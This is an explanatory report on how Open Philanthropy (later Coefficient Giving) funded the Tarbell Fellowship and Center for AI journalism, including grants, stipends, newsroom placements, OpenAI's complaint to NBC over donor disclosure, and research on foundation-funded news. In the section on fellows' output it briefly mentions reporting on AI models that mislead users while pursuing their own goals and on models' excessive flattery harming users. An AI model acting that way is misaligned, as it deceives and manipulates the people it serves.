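# Open Philanthropy's funding of the Tarbell Fellowship for AI journalism

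## How the fellowship began and why Open Philanthropy paid for it, 2022–2023

The Tarbell Fellowship is a one-year programme that trains journalists to cover artificial intelligence, places them in a newsroom for about nine months and pays them a stipend. It is named after Ida Tarbell, the American reporter whose exposé of Standard Oil ran in *McClure's* magazine from 1902 to 1904. Cillian Crosson launched the fellowship in 2022 at Training for Good, a small organisation that prepared people for careers in policy and journalism. It has since grown into the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that Crosson runs and that also gives grants to reporters and newsrooms. Open Philanthropy has supplied about nine-tenths of the recorded funding, according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants.

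Open Philanthropy mainly directs the giving of Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and then the software company Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former Wall Street Journal reporter. The couple set up a foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011 and began choosing grants with GiveWell, a charity evaluator. That partnership became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and an independent organisation in 2017, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative reference site on donors and advocacy groups. In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. InfluenceWatch attributes the change to a wish to distinguish the foundation's newer grantmaking from the original project. In *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, Semafor media editor Max Tani (2025) mentioned the new name together with the hiring of political communications staff, after a series of critical stories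 in Politico had bothered the foundation.

The foundation belongs to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can per unit of money or time. Some of the movement's money goes to cheap ways of saving lives in poor countries. Another large part goes to preventing disasters that could kill a great many people, and many of its donors put AI high on that list. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, effective altruists broadly believe that AI could seriously harm or even destroy humanity if people do not manage it carefully. In 2023 Moskovitz signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, which issued the statement, was an Open Philanthropy grantee. In its review of that year, the foundation listed increased awareness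 of AI's risks among the developments its money had helped along.

### Training for Good and the first call

Training for Good came out of Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator that recruits would-be founders and gives them seed money. The incubator's profile, *Training for Good*, lists the founders as Steve Thompson, Jan-Willem van Putten and Crosson. They started in 2021 with a seed grant of $175,000 and had raised $1.54 million by January 2023.

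Training for Good spent its first year trying about seven programmes, including courses in salary negotiation and grantmaking, and kept only one, the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, which paid people to work at European think tanks. In a November 2022 post, it said it wanted to test whether the same model would work in other careers, and that it had chosen journalism because the field was potentially influential and unusually hard to enter. It thought it could do this well without expertise in journalism, because it saw the work as finding entry-level openings, arranging mentors, placements and stipends, and vetting candidates.

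Training for Good also chose journalism because it saw effective altruists' careers as a portfolio to diversify, which helps to explain the later funding. If too many effective altruists go into the same few jobs, each extra person adds less, and since nobody knows which careers do the most good, it makes sense to try several. Journalism looked underrepresented, so the fellowship would move the effective altruism movement's talent a little closer to the ideal spread. Training for Good expected the movement to provide a steady supply of candidates.

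The first call for applicants, *Applications for the 2023 Tarbell Fellowship now open (one-year journalism programme)* (Cillian_ and Training for Good, 2022), went up on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, on 2 September 2022. Cillian_ is Crosson's user name. The call was aimed at people in the first five years of a journalism career who wanted to cover "important topics such as global poverty and existential risks" (risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects). By November the fellowship's description also listed animal welfare, but neither version mentioned AI.

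Fellows would get a stipend of $35,000 to $50,000, depending on where they lived and their circumstances. The year would open with two weeks of talks and workshops in Oxford in March 2023. After that the fellowship was mostly remote, and the stipend could support either a placement at a publication or freelance work. The whole cohort would meet online every week for training and writing assignments, and each fellow would have a call every fortnight with a mentor. The mentors were journalists with experience at the New York Times, the Economist, the BBC and Future Perfect, a section of Vox.

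Explaining the fellowship's purpose in November 2022, Training for Good wrote that journalists could hold powerful people to account, encourage good policies and inspire readers to take "specific high-impact actions". Any newsroom would share the first aim, but encouraging policies and getting readers to act are closer to advocacy. Training for Good did not comment on the difference.

### The EA Infrastructure Fund's starting money

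In October 2022, the month applications closed, Training for Good received $593,334 from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which funds projects that build the effective altruism movement. According to Longterm Wiki's *12-month budget*, a copy of the grant record, the grant was for a year's budget, covering salaries for the equivalent of 4.5 full-time staff and stipends to help trainees into careers in "AI governance, journalism, etc". The money therefore covered the whole organisation, including its European policy work. Manifund's database credits all of it to the Tarbell Center, so it overstates the amount that went to journalism, but the published purpose does not show what that amount was.

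The grant to Training for Good was roughly fourteen times the fund's average for 2022, when it approved 264 applications for a total of about $11.3 million, or some $43,000 each. The fund did not publish its reasons for the grant. Barnes and Zhang (2023) explained in *June 2023*, the fund's first report on its grants since 2021, that its managers had been short of time and had stopped prioritizing such reports. They chose to write up only grants from 2023 because those better reflected the fund's standards after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors.

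The nearest thing to a rationale for funding the Tarbell Fellowship is the explanation of a separate $114,411 grant for Training for Good's European policy fellowship. Michelle Hutchinson, who investigated that grant, thought stipends made sense because think tanks and graduates are both short of money. Three of the five people in an earlier cohort had found permanent jobs in EU policy, and the references were very positive. Her main worry was that the programme might draw people to Brussels who could have done more in Washington. Her argument for stipends applies easily to newsrooms, which are also short of money, but the Tarbell Fellowship had no past results to assess in October 2022 because it had not yet taken its first fellow.

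The Infrastructure Fund was also not fully separate from Open Philanthropy. In February 2022 Open Philanthropy had recommended $7,783,000 over two years for the Infrastructure Fund and a sister fund to pass on, according to Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds*. It later added $4,929,000 for the Infrastructure Fund alone. EA Funds, which houses both funds, acknowledged that Open Philanthropy had contributed a substantial proportion of their budgets over a year and had paid all of their operating costs. Max Daniel, who had chaired the Infrastructure Fund since mid-2021, took a job at Open Philanthropy in November 2022, a month after the grant to Training for Good, and for a time held both posts. Nobody can trace individual dollars through a pooled fund, but some of the fellowship's starting money very probably came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

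The Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation, another early donor, gave in 2023, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, which does not list the amount.

### The first fellows

More than 950 people applied for the first year. Training for Good had expected to take up to ten but chose seven, Crosson wrote in September 2023. Tarbell later counted five full-time fellows in a fundraising appeal, so the other two may have been part-time. According to both Crosson's post and the appeal, three fellows worked at TIME, one at Coda, and one as a freelancer with the New Yorker.

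Few of the fellows became AI reporters. Of the four whose next steps Tarbell's appeal described, only one, who had found philanthropic funding for his journalism, was going to cover risks from AI. TIME hired Anna Gordon, who expected to make her career covering global development. Another fellow went to Semafor and planned to write about nuclear policy and national security, and the New Yorker freelancer had an article coming out on violence between intimate partners. These results roughly match the aims of the first call. Charity Entrepreneurship's profile set a target of two to four journalists in full-time jobs at major outlets in 2023, and the hires at TIME and Semafor reach the bottom of that range.

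### The turn to AI

By the summer of 2023 Training for Good was changing course. That August it advertised on the EA Forum for an "AI Programme Lead", and the second call for fellows, *Tarbell Fellowship 2024* (Cillian_, 2023), appeared on 28 September. The programme had dropped global poverty and animal welfare and was now for people who wanted to cover AI. Fellows would spend about ten hours a week for eight weeks studying how AI works and how governments might regulate it, then nine months at a major newsroom. The programme has kept this structure since. Newsroom experience was desirable but not essential, and Crosson expected many applicants to come from machine-learning research or AI governance.

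The reasons for the fellowship had changed along with its subject. Crosson argued that few people who wanted to reduce the risks of advanced AI were going into journalism, although journalists could lead the public debate. He thought three dangers got much less attention than they deserved: researchers might lose control of advanced systems, malicious actors might turn them into weapons, and a flood of persuasive misinformation might undermine democracy. He said the fellowship would build a community of expert journalists to "focus the collective conversation on the most important risks from AI", draw attention to particular policy proposals and hold the big AI companies to account. In the same post, he asked for applicants who wanted the truth of a story "even when it conflicts with prior beliefs".

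This is the plainest early explanation of why a funder worried about catastrophe would pay for reporters. If the danger is real and the public underrates it, more knowledgeable coverage should lead to more pressure on companies and governments. Two years later the Tarbell Center (2025) set out the case more fully, based on two different claims. The first is that newsrooms cannot afford long investigations or specialist reporters, so AI companies can drop their voluntary safety commitments, or lobby against regulation, without anyone noticing. A reader with no view on extinction could accept that. The second is that too many journalists doubt that AI could transform society within twenty years or endanger it, because few have studied the evidence. This argument depends on the funder being right about AI, and its remedy is to change what reporters think is important. Much of the later argument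 over donor influence, which became public in late 2025, is about how much weight to give each claim.

### The September 2023 grant

Open Philanthropy made its first grant for the fellowship, to Training for Good, in the same month as the second call. Good Ventures' *Training for Good*, the public record of the award, lists three uses for the money: further support for the Tarbell Fellowship, general operating support for Training for Good, and an extension for one of the fellows at the time. Like the Infrastructure Fund's grant, it partly supported an organisation that also did other work, and Open Philanthropy did not publish how the money was divided.

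The foundation described the fellowship as one for journalists who wanted to cover "emerging technologies (especially artificial intelligence)", almost exactly the wording of Crosson's new call. It is unclear whether the money brought about the change of subject. The August job advertisement suggests that the change was under way before the award, but discussions about a grant usually start well before its official date.

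Open Philanthropy filed the grant under "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction" and gave no argument about the press. Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good* lists the programme as Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. Global catastrophic risks are worldwide disasters, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI, and capacity building means getting more capable people to work on them. This closely fits Training for Good's portfolio theory, with the fellows as new entrants to a field the funder wanted to enlarge. Good Ventures records that Open Philanthropy funded Training for Good's European policy fellowship in January 2025 under a different heading, potential risks from advanced AI.

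In May 2024 Open Philanthropy's website listed the 2023 grant as $575,000. It now lists $999,000, with a note that the foundation updated the figure in February 2025. Open Philanthropy did not publish a reason for the extra $424,000 or change its description of the grant's uses, so the addition could have gone to the fellowship, to Training for Good's other work or to both. Good Ventures and Longterm Wiki both list the full $999,000 under September 2023, though that is 74% more than the foundation had announced by the spring of 2024.

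Tarbell was still short of money as it prepared for its first year devoted to AI. Before choosing the 2024 fellows, it wrote in the appeal that its total funding gap was $405,000. About $305,000 of that was for operations and the rest of the 2024 fellowship's budget, and most of the remainder was for a conference in Oxford and a pilot scheme to help a wider range of writers place articles on AI. Tarbell planned for five fellows. To help donors judge the programme, it forecast a 60% chance that, five years later, at least one in five of them would be at a major newsroom and devoting at least a fifth of their writing to AI.

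## Larger grants and more newsroom placements, 2024 to autumn 2025

Open Philanthropy gave Tarbell $816,000 for general support in November 2024 and $2,888,000 for operating costs in August 2025. The second grant was three and a half times as large as the first, and nearly three times the $999,000 that Training for Good had received for the fellowship and its other work. The stated purposes of the two grants don't mention particular placements or stories, or show how Tarbell divided the money.

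Open Philanthropy's Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building programme made the 2023 and 2025 grants, and a different Open Philanthropy programme made the 2024 one. The capacity-building programme does not focus on the press. Its director, Eli Rose, also works on a wider fund for projects that fall outside the foundation's dedicated AI and biosecurity funds. One reason for that fund, according to Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, is that relatively few people research such risks or work full-time to prevent them. The same reasoning fitted the 2023 grant, though a newsroom that takes a fellow would presumably see the benefit only as having someone to cover technology.

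### How a fellowship year works

Applications open in the autumn, and the training starts the following June. For the 2026 intake, candidates sent a CV, short answers and one to three writing samples by 7 January, according to the Tarbell Center's job advertisement, *Tarbell AI Journalism Fellowship*. Those who passed this stage took a timed writing test of two to four hours, then had hour-long interviews in March with Tarbell staff and possible host newsrooms. For 2027–28, Tarbell has scheduled its own interviews before the newsrooms', so in effect the newsrooms choose from Tarbell's shortlist.

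In October 2025, Tarbell's operations director, Sawyer Bernath, was recruiting staff to run the fellowship. Bernath's post, *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell* (sawyer, 2025), listed "vetting 2,000+ applications" among the duties. Tarbell planned to take 20 fellows in 2026, so about one applicant in a hundred would get a place.

The Tarbell Center has changed how it describes the applicants it wants. In its call for 2025, on the EA Forum, it wrote that ideal applicants "are concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence" and repeated Crosson's 2023 point that people who want to reduce those risks neglect journalism. A year later, on the same forum, it asked for people who were "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence" and left out the point about neglect. Both calls kept the 2023 aim of drawing attention to specific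 policy proposals.

The older wording is hard to reconcile with Tarbell's statement on its website, quoted by the Washington Examiner, that it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". A good reporter who thought the risks were overblown would have had reason not to answer the 2025 call. The new wording removes that obstacle, although the EA Forum still reaches mostly people who already take the risks seriously. The 2026 job advertisement, aimed at a general audience, asked only for a deep interest in AI and its effects on society.

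The training has become much longer. Fellows in 2024 were to study for about ten hours a week over eight weeks. The 2025 and 2026 courses lasted ten weeks, and the 2026 course included guest lectures, graded assignments and mentoring by experienced journalists. The next course is full-time and runs from 7 June to 6 August 2027, according to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*. Because some fellows come from newsrooms and others from research or policy, the staff teach both reporting and the basics of AI. Tarbell then pays for the fellows to attend a week-long summit of talks and workshops, which was held in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2025 and 2026.

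The placement lasts from September to May. Fellows work full-time as reporters and may not study for a degree at the same time. Tarbell rarely arranges visas, and only if the host newsroom agrees, so most fellows need the right to work in the United States, the United Kingdom or Hong Kong, where its partner newsrooms are.

Tarbell pays the fellow, and the host newsroom edits and checks the work. The Washington Examiner reported that fellows' stories go through the same fact-checking as everything else the host newsroom publishes. The formal employer may differ between placements, since Tarbell told 2026 applicants only that placement details vary by outlet. The arrangement appeals to newsrooms because they get a reporter they don't have to pay. NBC News took on its Tarbell fellow a month before it announced major layoffs in October 2025.

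Crosson told the Washington Examiner that fellows and their newsrooms have "complete autonomy from Tarbell", and Tarbell's website says neither Tarbell nor its donors have any editorial control. Tarbell still picks the candidates, designs the course, and can pay for a fellow to stay on after the first placement. It offered the 2025 fellows extensions of up to 24 months if both sides were interested, and it now offers a possible extra year. Fellows who want an extension have some reason to care what Tarbell thinks of their work, though there is no public sign that Tarbell has ever used this power to influence coverage.

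### Stipends and cohorts

Tarbell's pay hardly moved in the first three years and has since risen quickly.

| Intake | Fellows | Senior fellows |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $35,000–50,000 | – |
| 2024 | up to $50,000 | – |
| 2025 | up to $50,000 | – |
| 2026 | $60,000–80,000 | $90,000–110,000 |
| 2027 | $75,000–120,000 | $115,000–135,000 |

The 2025 stipend covered the nine-month placement, so the maximum was equivalent to about $67,000 a year. For 2026, Tarbell added a senior rank for people with at least five years' experience in journalism or AI. *Tarbell Center fellowship applications are now open* (Roush, 2026), a notice on the trade site Talking Biz News, lists the 2027–28 rates and a new minimum of seven years' experience for senior fellows. Pay for other fellows now depends on experience as well as the cost of living. The fellowship began as a way into journalism, an underpaid field,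 but can now also attract people who already work in it.

These stipends account for only part of the 2025 grant. Sixteen fellows at $50,000 each would cost at most $800,000, or 28% of the $2,888,000. In a fundraising appeal that September, the Tarbell Center gave the maximum stipend as $70,000, which would raise the total to $1.12 million. Some of the grant may instead have gone to the 2026 intake, for which Tarbell planned to take 15 ordinary fellows and five senior ones. They would cost $1.75 million at the top of the advertised rates, leaving more than $1.1 million for staff, training and Tarbell's other programmes.

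The Washington Examiner counted seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025. Bye, a 2024 fellow, recalls in *AI Journalist* that eight were chosen that year from more than 500 candidates. Applications had fallen from at least 950 in the first year, probably because the fellowship was now only for people who wanted to write about AI.

The hosts in 2024 included MIT Technology Review, The Information and TIME. When Tarbell advertised the 2025 fellowship, it listed large outlets, such as the Los Angeles Times, The Verge and the South China Morning Post, and small specialist ones, such as Platformer, ChinaTalk and Understanding AI, as well as Lawfare, Euractiv and The Dispatch. The Guardian, Bloomberg and NBC News also took fellows that year. By October 2026, the Tarbell Center displayed the logos of NPR, CBS News, USA Today, CNBC, Scientific American and the Seattle Times among its partners. Tarbell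 has therefore moved towards newsrooms with large general audiences, where one specialist can reach many more people who do not already follow AI.

### Reporting grants, residencies and Transformer

Outside the fellowship, Tarbell also gives freelancers and staff reporters grants for individual reporting projects. These can cover any cost, including the journalist's time. In 2025 they ranged from $1,000 to $15,000, and Tarbell planned to give out $350,000 that year. *Tarbell Center opens grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2025) lists the subjects Tarbell wanted covered, including leading AI companies, possible harms, policymaking, the use of AI by governments and armed forces, and how AI might reshape society "(or not)".

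By September 2025, Tarbell had funded more than 25 projects. They included an investigation of the weapons company Anduril's ambitions in Britain, published by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and Politico, and *Power Hungry*, on AI's demand for energy, in MIT Technology Review. Tarbell also funded an article in Le Monde on how to evaluate the safety of AI models, published around the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The Le Monde article is the closest of the three to the concerns of Tarbell's main funder.

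By the summer of 2026 the maximum grant was $20,000. *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026) lists six subjects for that round, including the effects of AI on jobs and developments in China. Tarbell does not edit the stories these grants fund, but its list of subjects influences which stories reporters propose.

The residencies give senior writers time to pursue a long investigation, start a new venture or learn about AI. By September 2025, Tarbell had supported three residents. Nathaniel Popper, a former technology correspondent at the New York Times, spent six months on research and then joined Bloomberg as an editor. Yi-Ling Liu, previously China editor at Rest of World, was covering Chinese AI. Shakeel Hashim, a former news editor at the Economist, stayed at Tarbell to run Transformer, an online publication about "the power and politics of transformative AI".

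Unlike the rest of Tarbell's work, Transformer reaches readers directly rather than through an outside newsroom. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* also states its views, which are that transformative AI may be close enough to take seriously and could pose risks to society as a whole. The editors do not claim to know how likely this is, and they say they want to publish a range of opinions. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. The editors say that no funder chooses, reviews or influences their stories, and they promise to disclose the relationship whenever they report on a funder or interview someone who works there.

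Transformer also claims editorial independence from Tarbell, its publisher, but the separation is weaker there. Transformer discloses that Hashim belongs to Tarbell's leadership team and was previously head of communications at the Center for Effective Altruism. The argument that Open Philanthropy was paying for a point of view is stronger for Transformer than for a fellow at Bloomberg, but Transformer's readers can easily find out what its editors believe and who pays them.

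In its September 2025 appeal, the Tarbell Center said Transformer had more than 6,000 subscribers and had "positively influenced AI discourse", pointing to citations by the New York Times, the Financial Times and others. The citations show that other journalists read Transformer, but they are weak evidence that it has improved the debate. Tarbell wanted to increase the readership to more than 40,000 and employ a team of five. It also hoped to double the reporting grants, support eight residents a year by 2027 and begin making grants to newsrooms. It said these plans required another $6.4 million, more than twice what Open Philanthropy had given it a month earlier.

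### What fellows wrote and where they went

The broadest survey of the fellows' output comes from a critic, the Washington Examiner, which reviewed articles by the 2025 cohort and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most common topics. Fellows wrote about chatbots that might encourage self-harm or eating disorders, deepfakes and misinformation, and models that mislead users while pursuing their own goals. Other stories covered cheating with AI, biased models, leaks of sensitive data and data centres' energy use. The fellow at NBC News reported accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence its critics.

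Most of these subjects are common in technology reporting. Cheating, bias and energy use worry many people who have no interest in effective altruists' particular fear, a loss of control over advanced AI. Only the stories about models that mislead their users clearly reflect that fear. The Examiner did not report how many articles covered each subject or compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets, so its review cannot show whether Tarbell's fellows are unusually pessimistic about AI.

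The Washington Examiner also found a handful of stories about AI's benefits, usually by fellows who had written critical ones too. Vincent Chow, whom Tarbell had placed at the South China Morning Post, wrote two stories that an ordinary business reporter might well have written. In October 2025, he reported that a Chinese technology company had made its research more efficient with AI. A few days later, he covered a study which found that AI models' excessive flattery could be harming users' mental health.

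Some fellows arrive with firm opinions about AI and state them publicly. Lynette Bye, who became a fellow at the start of 2024, writes on a personal website that "AI is a big deal" and that it is most likely to go well if people clearly understand what is happening. Bye now publishes a Substack newsletter and writes for other outlets.

Tarbell reported in September 2025 that 42% of its full-time alumni had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets. That is probably five people out of 12, assuming the alumni were the five full-time fellows Tarbell had counted in 2023 and the seven from 2024. The rest were freelancing, had left journalism for work that Tarbell considered useful, or had stayed with their hosts for another year at Tarbell's expense. Tarbell did not say how many of those in the journalism jobs were covering AI, and few of the 2023 fellows had gone on to do so.

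### Outside assessments

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, gave the warmest review. In September 2025 he recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects and comment on them. Several fellows had interviewed him for articles. In a comment under the Tarbell Center's appeal, he wrote that they were often less experienced than their senior colleagues but asked better questions and wrote better articles. He said they had read the relevant paper, made far fewer factual errors than the average journalist, and pressed on the limitations of the research.

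Hobbhahn said that "better" did not mean agreeing with him. As a frequent source, he is well placed to notice mistakes about AI safety research, but he cannot tell whether fellows are equally good on subjects further from their training. People in the field also benefit when reporters take their papers seriously.

Marcus Abramovitch, another donor on Manifund, gave $7,500 in October after talking to Crosson for about an hour and a half. He thought Tarbell had done more or better work on AI journalism than anyone else, but worried that it wanted to grow too quickly and had not been very cost-effective. He admitted he had not done many calculations. Part of his confidence came from Hobbhahn's endorsement, so their favourable opinions are not fully independent.

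Abramovitch also disliked Tarbell's efforts to raise money from donors other than Open Philanthropy, and its offer to have another fund match their gifts. He saw both as a kind of tragedy of the commons, in which each charity gains by competing for donations but the movement as a whole loses. A journalism organisation that already gets most of its money from one foundation would become even more dependent on it if it stopped seeking other donors, though doing so may be sensible for most charities.

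Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, doubted that the field needed much more money in a November 2025 review, which Manifund reproduces in its database entry for the Tarbell Center. He said there was already plenty of technology reporting, with more every day, and wondered whether aspiring AI reporters "even need fellowships". But he thought a fairly small sum per person could help people get started, and he would have been happy for Tarbell to receive a good deal more.

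Mowshowitz's doubt bears on whether the grants achieved anything. Tarbell's stipend adds nine months of coverage if the newsroom would not otherwise have hired an AI reporter, but mainly saves the newsroom money if it would have. The NBC layoffs make it plausible that at least one newsroom would not have hired one, but nobody has shown how often this is true.

All three reviewers work in or close to AI safety, and they offered impressions. No systematic evaluation of the fellowship appears to exist. Tarbell has mostly set targets for volume. It first aimed for 1,000 high-quality stories at major outlets by 2029, according to an early fundraising page for the Tarbell Center, and later for 10,000 by 2030. Neither target comes with a definition of high quality. A better test would compare fellows' careers and articles with those of finalists who narrowly missed a place. Tarbell has received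 more than 2,000 applications, so it could probably run this comparison.

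## OpenAI's complaint to NBC News and the argument over donor influence, late 2025

The public argument over Tarbell's donors began with a story by NBC News's Tarbell fellow in mid-October 2025. It reported that OpenAI had sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to nonprofits that criticised it. According to *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), an extract on the San Francisco Foundation's website, at least seven groups had received them in the preceding months. The groups thought the demands were too broad and looked like intimidation. The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk, and OpenAI suggested that the nonprofits were connected to him.

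The basic facts of the dispute did not depend on NBC's reporter, because other reporters were covering it and OpenAI did not deny issuing subpoenas. Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, wrote about Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety nonprofit Encode, who had received two subpoenas in August, one for Encode and one for himself. Calvin said a sheriff had come to his home, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He also said OpenAI had demanded his communications with state lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees about SB 53, a California AI transparency law that Encode supported. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, played down the subpoenas as routine fact-finding in the Musk case.

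Tani reported in Semafor on 7 December that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC about who paid for the reporting, not about the reporting itself. Its representatives pointed out that Tarbell paid the author and that one of Tarbell's donors, the Future of Life Institute, appeared in the story. The institute warns about the dangers of AI and was among the opponents that OpenAI allegedly wanted to silence. NBC then quietly added a note to the article disclosing the connection.

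*Tarbell* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's public record of its donation, lists $150,000 for Tarbell's reporting grants, which pay established journalists to investigate current and future harms from AI. The donation was about a twentieth of what Open Philanthropy gave Tarbell in August 2025, and its stated purpose does not include the fellowship. OpenAI still had a point, because a gift to one programme can free up money for another, and readers would reasonably want to know that a group in the story helped to fund the organisation paying its author. NBC could easily have found the connection, since the institute had published the grant in February, eight months before the article.

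### Disclosure and the editorial firewall

NBC's omission fits a wider pattern in donor-funded news. NORC at the University of Chicago's *Journalism and Philanthropy* (2023), a survey of American funders and newsrooms, found that more of them needed written policies on naming donors and handling conflicts of interest, and that foundations were giving more to for-profit newsrooms. The survey drew responses from 129 funders and 431 news organisations, according to Media Impact Funders' *Journalism and Philanthropy*.

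Tarbell's written policy on independence covers fellows' work as well as their selection. In its profile on the job site Idealist, the Tarbell Center says that the journalists it supports follow their own investigations, not its preferences, though some of its programmes have "priority focus areas". Crosson told Semafor that a strict firewall separates Tarbell's funding from fellows' work, and that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". Report for America, which also places reporters in newsrooms, makes much the same promise in its *Fundraising Guidelines*, which say that host newsrooms keep full editorial control and donors have no influence over what the reporters write.

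A firewall is meant to stop a donor from shaping a story, and disclosure helps readers who cannot check the firewall themselves. There is no evidence that the firewall failed at NBC, but the disclosure came late. Transformer, Tarbell's own publication, promises to tell readers whenever it reports on a funder. A similar rule for fellows' stories would have required disclosure of the Future of Life Institute's donation when the story was published.

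Indirect connections are harder to disclose. Open Philanthropy has also funded the Future of Life Institute, according to the Washington Examiner, and it supports many of the other groups that AI reporters call for comment. A fellow could write about one of these groups without mentioning any Tarbell donor, even though Open Philanthropy was funding both the group and the organization paying the fellow. Disclosing every such link might put a note on a large share of fellows' stories about AI safety, and readers might soon ignore it. Disclosing only direct donations to Tarbell is simpler, but it leaves out Open Philanthropy's indirect connections, which matter most because it has given far more than anyone else.

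### The Washington Examiner and Semafor reports

The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, published its article in November 2025, around the time Semafor began asking about the fellowship. It accused a network of donors of paying to "insert reporters in major newsrooms" who then amplified the donors' worries about AI. Its main evidence was its own review of the 2025 fellows' articles. The review lacked the counts and comparisons needed to show that Tarbell's money had changed what these newsrooms published. Editors would probably have run some of the stories anyway, such as those on deepfakes or on chatbots and self-harm.

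The Examiner also argued that negative headlines get far more attention from readers, and that those about AI often match effective altruists' concerns. But if bad news attracts readers, any newsroom has a commercial reason to run alarming stories about AI, whoever pays the reporter.

The Examiner also gave the example of The Argument, a centre-left publication to which Open Philanthropy gave $1 million in June 2025 for journalism on abundance, progress and economic growth. The Argument later published a piece arguing that people should be able to sue AI companies, and a favourable review of a book arguing that those companies are risking humanity's destruction. The grant was for other subjects, and the editors may have held these views already. The Examiner offered no evidence that the money had affected the coverage.

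Tani's article in Semafor, which had more new reporting, described the complaint as part of a fight between people who want AI to develop quickly with few restrictions, including OpenAI and the Trump administration, and those who want guardrails, including many effective altruists. The first group and its allies believed that newsrooms were accepting free labour and favouring one ideology. People familiar with the placements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media, which owns The Verge, would not discuss the arrangement on the record, but said that fellows work under the newsroom's own editors. An executive at an outlet that had worked with Tarbell said OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward".

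Semafor disclosed that it had also taken on a Tarbell fellow earlier in 2025, but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani did not explain why, so little can be concluded about the fellowship from this.

Crosson said it was "telling" that OpenAI was trying to discredit independent reporting instead of addressing its findings. OpenAI declined to comment to Semafor, and Tani reported no factual objection from the company, which supports Crosson's point. But Crosson's published statement did not address the missing disclosure, the only thing NBC had changed.

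Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's director of communications, said the foundation had no involvement in coverage decisions and had every reason to believe Tarbell and the newsrooms upheld good editorial standards. Bajekal also said the foundation's view, that AI has enormous potential but could pose unprecedented risks, was common sense shared across the political spectrum. Before joining the foundation, Bajekal was executive editor of Time, which has had four Tarbell fellows.

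Tani thought the fellows had done interesting work and found scoops. Some of their stories were positive about AI, and some criticised OpenAI or its rival Anthropic. But with trust in the media at a record low, he advised editors to "think twice" before taking in journalists paid by an outside organisation with an ideological point of view. An accurate story can still lose credibility if its subject can point to who paid for it, as OpenAI did.

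Tani acknowledged that news organisations had already loosened the boundary between editorial work and revenue. Many take a cut of sales when readers buy products they recommend, and podcast hosts read advertisements. He also asked a leading thinker on media ethics in nonprofits about Tarbell, but that person declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

### Research on foundation-funded journalism

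Scholars had done little research on the question that Tarbell's critics and defenders were arguing over. Lincoln (2025) reviewed the research on journalism philanthropy and found it limited despite the large growth in funding.

*Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism* (Scott, Bunce and Wright, 2019) examines nonprofit international news in English, a field that depends heavily on foundations because it rarely pays for itself. The study draws on 74 interviews from 2017 with people at ten foundations, 13 news outlets and nine intermediaries. The intermediaries passed foundations' money on to journalists and newsrooms, as Tarbell does.

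The foundations generally did not try to control what journalists wrote. Many avoided open calls for proposals because newsrooms might start chasing whatever subject a funder named. Instead, funders and editors talked privately until they found shared interests, which in one case took almost three years. Tarbell, by contrast, publishes a list of subjects for its reporting grants. This is more open and easier for outsiders to use, but it carries the risk that those foundations were trying to avoid.

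The funders also had a selfish reason not to interfere with journalists. Many wanted news to help change policy or behaviour, and trusted journalism was more useful for this than sponsored content, which readers tend to discount. The same incentive should discourage Coefficient Giving from interfering at NBC or Bloomberg, since a scandal would destroy much of the trust that made the journalism useful to it.

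Even so, Scott and colleagues found that the money led newsrooms to spend more time on marketing, administration and reports to funders, and to produce more long explanatory pieces on subjects close to the foundations' priorities. Most of the foundations wanted evidence of impact, which gave journalists a reason to think about the outcomes of their stories. Most also preferred to pay for specific projects. Open Philanthropy's 2024 and 2025 grants to Tarbell were for general support and operating costs, so Tarbell probably had more freedom over its spending than most of these outlets.

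In *The New Advertisers*, Ferrucci and Nelson (2019) reached a harsher conclusion from about 40 interviews with journalists at American nonprofit news sites and staff at foundations. They compared foundations to the advertisers who paid for most twentieth-century news. Journalists had long considered it unethical for advertisers to influence editorial decisions, but foundations often gave money on the understanding that they would have some influence. Ferrucci and Nelson found this influence more in decisions behind the scenes than in published stories. Some funders, for instance, encourage newsrooms to adopt particular technologies or ways of engaging with audiences, which can use up money that might have paid for reporters.

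The two studies differ on how much influence funders seek, but both find that this influence mostly operates before anyone writes a story. Both rely on what people with a stake in the matter told researchers, and neither measured the effect of funding on published articles. They also mainly concern nonprofit outlets, some of which could not survive without foundation money. Bloomberg could easily survive without a Tarbell fellow, so it should be better able to resist pressure from funders.

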